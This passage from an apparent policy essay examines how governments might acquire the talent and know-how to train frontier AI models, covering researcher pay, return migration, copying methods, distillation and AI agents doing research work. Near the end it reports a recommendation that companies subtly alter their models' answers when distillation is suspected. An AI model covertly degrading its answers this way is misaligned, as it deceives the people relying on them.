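These numbers can't be compared with CSET's because Field and colleagues asked what might stop AI systems from taking over AI research, a question premised on human labour becoming less scarce. They also invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

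### Can only a few hundred people lead a frontier run?

People who think talent is the scarcest input often say that only a few hundred people can lead a frontier training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes a similar claim and gives its sources. It starts from the contributors that six developers list for their models.

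| Model | Listed contributors |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists, so the drafters estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers in all. They add that a much smaller group, "likely numbering in the hundreds", is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who then ran Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of compute.

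Luan has the experience to judge. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath's 2025 interview for The Verge, he recalls leading OpenAI's research and engineering teams when they built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later Google's work on PaLM. But his figure is an estimate of how many people he would trust with the job, not a count of those who could do it. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, so few people get the chance to earn that trust. Such an estimate can also leave out capable people, since hardly anyone in 2023 would have included DeepSeek's young researchers.

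In the same interview, Luan compares a frontier developer to a factory that keeps turning out better models. If he is right, a country that hired several of the 150 people he mentions would still have to build the systems and processes they are used to.

The figure of 5,000 is also rough. About a quarter of the people on V3's list were annotators or business staff, and if the same were true of all six lists, the total would fall from 2,708 to about 2,060. Scher, who considers how governments could monitor AI researchers, regards tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate, because people outside the companies' author lists could contribute too. A government needs a narrower number, which nobody can work out from author lists: how many people have run one part of a large training project and would be willing to move.

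### What junior researchers earn

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. At DeepSeek they earn 50,000–100,000 yuan a month, with 14 monthly payments a year, or about $100,000–200,000 annually.

Epoch AI says American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power, but its dollar figures seem to use the market exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar. If goods and services in China cost roughly half as much as in the United States, DeepSeek's salaries are worth $200,000–400,000 at American prices, and much of the gap disappears.

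A government that can buy a large cluster can afford junior researchers' salaries. Fifty researchers at $350,000 each would cost $17.5 million a year, about 6% of the price of 10,000 chips. Public pay scales may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Senior researchers can cost much more, since a few have received offers on the scale of Meta's.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) attributes poorer countries' difficulty in keeping AI talent to both higher salaries and better resources abroad. For researchers who train models, those resources include chips, so a cluster can help with recruitment if new staff can use it for experiments.

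### Who comes home

Of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Everyone in this sample wrote a paper for a Chinese company, so it leaves out people who left China and joined Google or OpenAI for good. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a Chinese researcher abroad is to return.

Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. According to a leaked staff list reported by The Economist, half the staff at Meta's new laboratory in 2025 were from China.

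Both patterns can be true at once because so many people leave. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, reports that Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. A small fraction of such a group could staff several companies like DeepSeek. A country with 2,000 students abroad would need a far higher share of them to return.

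*Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) follows researchers from the start of their careers, which avoids the problem with the DeepSeek sample. It uses publication records for 157,471 people across all the sciences. About 27,000 began in India and later published from another country, and 26.6% of those came back. The true return rate may be somewhat higher, since recent leavers have had little time to return and some people stop publishing when they return.

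That leaves roughly 20,000 Indian researchers abroad. If one in 200 had worked on large models, India would have about 100 people to try to recruit, more than the number who built models every day at Arcee and Motif combined. The study doesn't separate AI from other fields, so the actual number is unknown.

Data on Europe and the Gulf are thinner. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses career profiles instead of papers, so it can include engineers who never publish. It found that in Europe in 2022, AI workers moved from several other industries into technology and business services more often than the moves of non-AI workers would predict. These are moves between industries, so they don't show how many people Europe gained or lost. For the Gulf, the public evidence is mostly individual careers, such as those of the researchers who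 left after building Falcon's dataset.

### Three sources of people, at three speeds

Hiring people who already work on large models is the fastest option, but visas, notice periods and negotiations still usually take months. Meta's rebuilt laboratory released its first model about ten months after its main round of hiring.

Bringing a citizen home can be just as quick, but a country can only rely on this if enough of its citizens have learned the work abroad. One returning leader can make a large difference in a young field. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes how the movement of a few scientists affected which countries developed computer weather forecasting after the Second World War. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had built up American meteorology, returned to Sweden in 1947. In 1954 Sweden was among the first countries to make regular forecasts by computer. Rossby also had a machine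 to work with, because Sweden had built one of the fastest computers of the time.

Training people at home takes longest if a country must first build a strong university and research system, which can take decades. In CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources to Build the Domestic Talent*, 77% of respondents, all with American doctorates in AI, ranked such a system first or second among the things a country needs. A country that already produces good graduates can move much faster. DeepSeek, for example, moved quickly with a mostly young team.

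Chips lose their value while researchers are being trained. One respondent to CSET's 2022 survey said that investments in people last 30 to 40 years, while hardware lasts three to five. If a government funded its first doctoral places in 2027 and installed its whole cluster in 2028, the students would finish around 2032, when the chips would be four years old and close to the end of their useful life. The government would do better to buy a small cluster at first, let recruits and recent graduates practise on it, and order the rest when they are ready to use it.

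## Whether a country can acquire know-how from outside

A shortage of know-how holds a country back only until it acquires some. Suppose a government buys 10,000 chips for $300 million and expects to use them for four years. Each idle month wastes about $6.3 million. If the government can assemble a capable team within three months, it loses about $19 million, which is tolerable. If assembling the team takes two years, it loses half the value of the cluster.

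How long a country can wait for know-how also depends on its goal. A model for public services is still useful if it arrives a year late, but a country aiming at the frontier has to learn faster than the leaders improve.

### Three ways to catch up

Epoch AI considers three ways developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. They could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could put them ahead, though the other two might bring them close enough for a later breakthrough to do so.

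The test for each is whether it raises the follower's compute efficiency by more than the leader's. In symbols:

R′ = R × g_L/g_F

Effective compute is compute multiplied by compute efficiency. A new method changes the leader's advantage in effective compute if it improves one side's efficiency more than the other's. Suppose the leader has 10 times the follower's effective compute. If the method triples efficiency for both, the ratio is still 10. If it quadruples the follower's efficiency and does nothing for the leader, the ratio falls to 2.5. Based on the relationship between effective compute and test scores that Mertens and colleagues estimated, the follower would then score 42% on a test where the leader scores 50%, up from 31% at the original ratio.

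By this test, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to have an advantage in invention. The leaders probably have the best researchers and more chips for testing ideas, and modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers have also produced notable methods, including multi-head latent attention and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that saves compute by grading each answer against other answers to the same question.

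That list may overstate the rich companies' contribution, since they could afford to show that an idea works at scale. About half the innovations in the analysis that Scher cites came from work on very few chips, but the leaders can read the same papers, so these ideas don't give followers an advantage.

### How fast methods spread

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Other developers soon released reasoning models of their own:

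| Model | Developer | Months after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 3 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5 |

Release dates are a poor guide to how long copying took. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement, although Anthropic's model was the last of these five to be released. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before showing it, so the others may have been further behind than the table suggests.

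The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 had even less help from its developer. They knew the broad outline of the design, but DeepMind published the details only on the day their paper appeared. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. A team that already knows the field can evidently get most of what it needs by learning that something works and roughly how.

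Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders kept improving. The leaders also copy from the followers, especially when the followers publish their models. For a rough sense of scale, the essay cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. That effect is far smaller than tenfold, though the study measured market value rather than capability.

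A country that wants a competent model below the frontier gains much more from copying, since it doesn't need to overtake anyone. It can start from published playbooks, code and datasets, but these don't contain everything that makes a model efficient. Mertens and colleagues studied how the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest exam score fell, and found that shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a newcomer using only public methods will need noticeably more compute for the same result.

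### Hiring veterans and buying expertise

Experienced engineers bring some of the know-how that published papers leave out. Some move from OpenAI to Mistral, for instance, while others leave universities for the companies with the most chips. The American share of this talent may be shrinking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone. Other countries may find it easier to recruit people who would once have gone there. However, few of those people will have worked on a frontier training run, because most such runs take place at the companies they didn't join.

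Employers can slow the departure of people with this know-how. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year. People who do move can legally take their general skills to a new job but not their old employer's code or data, so a national team that hired them would still have to build its own tools.

Contractors can be faster, because they arrive as a working team with their own software. Arcee's two partners supplied more than half the people credited on Trinity Large. But a country may lose the contractors' skills when the contract ends. Abu Dhabi lost much of this expertise after LightOn's researchers helped build the dataset for Falcon.

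Chip suppliers also offer expertise, since customers who can train models buy more chips. In 2023, staff from Cerebras, an American chip company, worked with the Abu Dhabi company Inception and the university MBZUAI to train Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters. MBZUAI has since trained much larger models, though it isn't clear how much of that skill came from Cerebras. A team that learns on one supplier's software may find it expensive to switch to another's chips.

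A government that wants to keep the skill should require in the contract that its own engineers be on duty during the contractor's run, with access to the code and logs. Collins's laser builders learned in a similar way, by spending time with people who had a working laser. The engineers could then train a smaller model on their own. A run with a tenth of Trinity Large's compute would take about nine hours on a 10,000-chip cluster.

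### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a weaker model (the student) to match the probabilities that a stronger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible token. Companies rarely release those probabilities for closed models, so developers usually train the student on the teacher's text alone.

DeepSeek used R1 to help compile about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. By the 6ND formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through that data takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A national cluster could do that in just over three minutes. The table gives the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

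| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics, though R1 is much larger, with 671 billion parameters in total. It lost more on science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's examples. That model scored only 47% on AIME, so training a small model on a strong model's examples worked much better than repeating the strong model's training method on a small one.

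The amount of compute that distillation saves varies greatly between tests. Epoch AI finds that distilling R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. This difference suggests that distillation transfers narrow skills better than general ability. There is little evidence on general ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

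The essay tentatively concludes from this that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. It rates distillation as the most promising of the three ways because it helps followers more than the leader. A leader can distil its best model into a cheaper one but has no stronger model to learn from.

The data is also cheap. Anthropic accused MiniMax of conducting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI converts into about 100 billion tokens by assuming 10,000 per exchange. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $1.5 million, or half a percent of the cluster's price.

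Permission to distil the best models is harder to get. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A national programme that wants to respect such terms can instead distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it, such as DeepSeek's R1, but that model would already trail the best ones.

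Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't make a team independent. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University project in the Reuters investigation selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Its researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

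### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by using a grey market of intermediaries and sharing premium subscriptions among many developers.

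China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called the allegations smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks that July. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

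The advisory's timeline is partly wrong or at least badly explained. It says DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of the models it lists came out after V3 and R1, and several, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models.

They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the allegation is true, the data could have influenced only the last part of the model's training.

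Even 100 billion tokens of distilled data would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could make a large difference to post-training, since the whole R1 dataset had only about 4 billion tokens.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and cited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. They have a point about pretraining. Moonshot had to keep a trillion-parameter run stable with a new optimiser, and training on Claude's answers would not have achieved that. The official's view is more plausible for coding and agent skills, where a strong model can demonstrate every step.

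If distillation is the main reason Chinese developers are only a short time behind the leaders, a country that copied the Chinese approach would need constant access to the leaders' newest models.

### AI systems as research engineers

AI systems may be able to supply the missing expertise. An early test of this was RE-Bench, which the non-profit evaluator METR published in 2024. It gave AI agents and human experts seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program that runs on a chip or using small experiments to choose settings for a larger training run. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours, spread over several attempts.

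AI has since become much better at long tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. It also describes an internal Anthropic test of research judgement, which compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test measures something close to the skill that a new national team lacks, though Anthropic ran it on its own model.

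In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. "Leads" roughly means the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. By the same method, the figure for February was less than 1%.

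A company's own model does not give an impartial assessment of that company's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when the data include other developers' models.

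### Why more code doesn't mean as much more research

Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code as before. To estimate what that means for research as a whole, METR (2026) used this formula in July:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall gain in a researcher's output, β is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times more code a researcher now writes per hour. σ measures how easily coding can substitute for other research work. When σ is 1, the formula becomes U = g^β, and total code output rises by a factor of g.

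If coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time, eight times as much code gives U = 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Setting σ to 0.5 or 2 hardly changes this result, after allowing for the time researchers shift between coding and other work. The rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, limits the gain. A national team of beginners would be weak at those tasks, so it might gain less from AI than an experienced team. Or it might gain more, because an AI system could explain an odd loss curve to people who have never seen one.

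### Help for newcomers or a lead for the rich?

Renting an AI model takes minutes and, unlike hiring researchers from abroad, requires no visa. The American agencies say the Chinese developer MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse its own software. Much of the work that delayed capable teams was well-defined debugging. An AI agent could check continuously for faults like the random-seed error in SmolLM3 and the missing data files in Apertus 1.5.

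The leaders can use the same help on a much larger scale. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August. If each cost $10 an hour, running 30,000 around the clock would cost $2.6 billion a year. A government could afford 500 agents, at $44 million a year, but they would compete with its researchers for experiment chips. In the production function, AI labour lets a developer use compute to supply L, so a shortage of people becomes a shortage of chips. The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario for full automation, in which only compute limits the pace of progress.

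Leaders can also use models they haven't released. Epoch AI expects AI assistance to become much more important within a few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a follower trails by four months while both sides improve at the same pace, and the leader then doubles its pace. These are the lags a year later:

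| Follower's new pace | Lag after one year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months |

A follower that gets the full benefit of AI assistance ends up less far behind the leader in time than before, because the leader passed the follower's level more recently. A follower that gets only half the benefit falls slightly further behind.

A newcomer may not get the full benefit from a rented model, because managing thousands of agents is itself a skill. Anthropic evidently regards some of what it has learned as worth protecting. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

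### Who can close each route

| Route | What the government controls | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and open weights | Copies it has downloaded | Developers can stop publishing, but can't recall old copies |
| Experienced engineers | Visas, pay, access to chips | Employers can match offers or enforce waiting periods |
| Contractors and chip suppliers | Contract terms | The supplier, or the supplier's government |
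| Distillation from closed models | Almost nothing | The developer, by blocking accounts or holding models back |
| Closed models as engineers | Its budget | The developer or its government, within days |

The fastest ways to acquire know-how from outside are mostly the easiest to cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June suspension came without notice and, at first, without exceptions for allies. A team that relies on distillation might also train on degraded examples without knowing it, because the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation.

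Governments have had less success in stopping the spread of knowledge that is already public. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but academic papers and open-source software spread the methods, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski expect open-weight models and mobile experts to weaken controls on AI in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because encryption software could run on an ordinary computer, while a training recipe is of little use without a computing cluster.

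Many open-weight models now come from China, which could also restrict them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing might do so if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country could still use the weights it had already downloaded, both for teaching and for programming. But after a year or two those models would be far behind the best ones, and the country would need people who could train a replacement.
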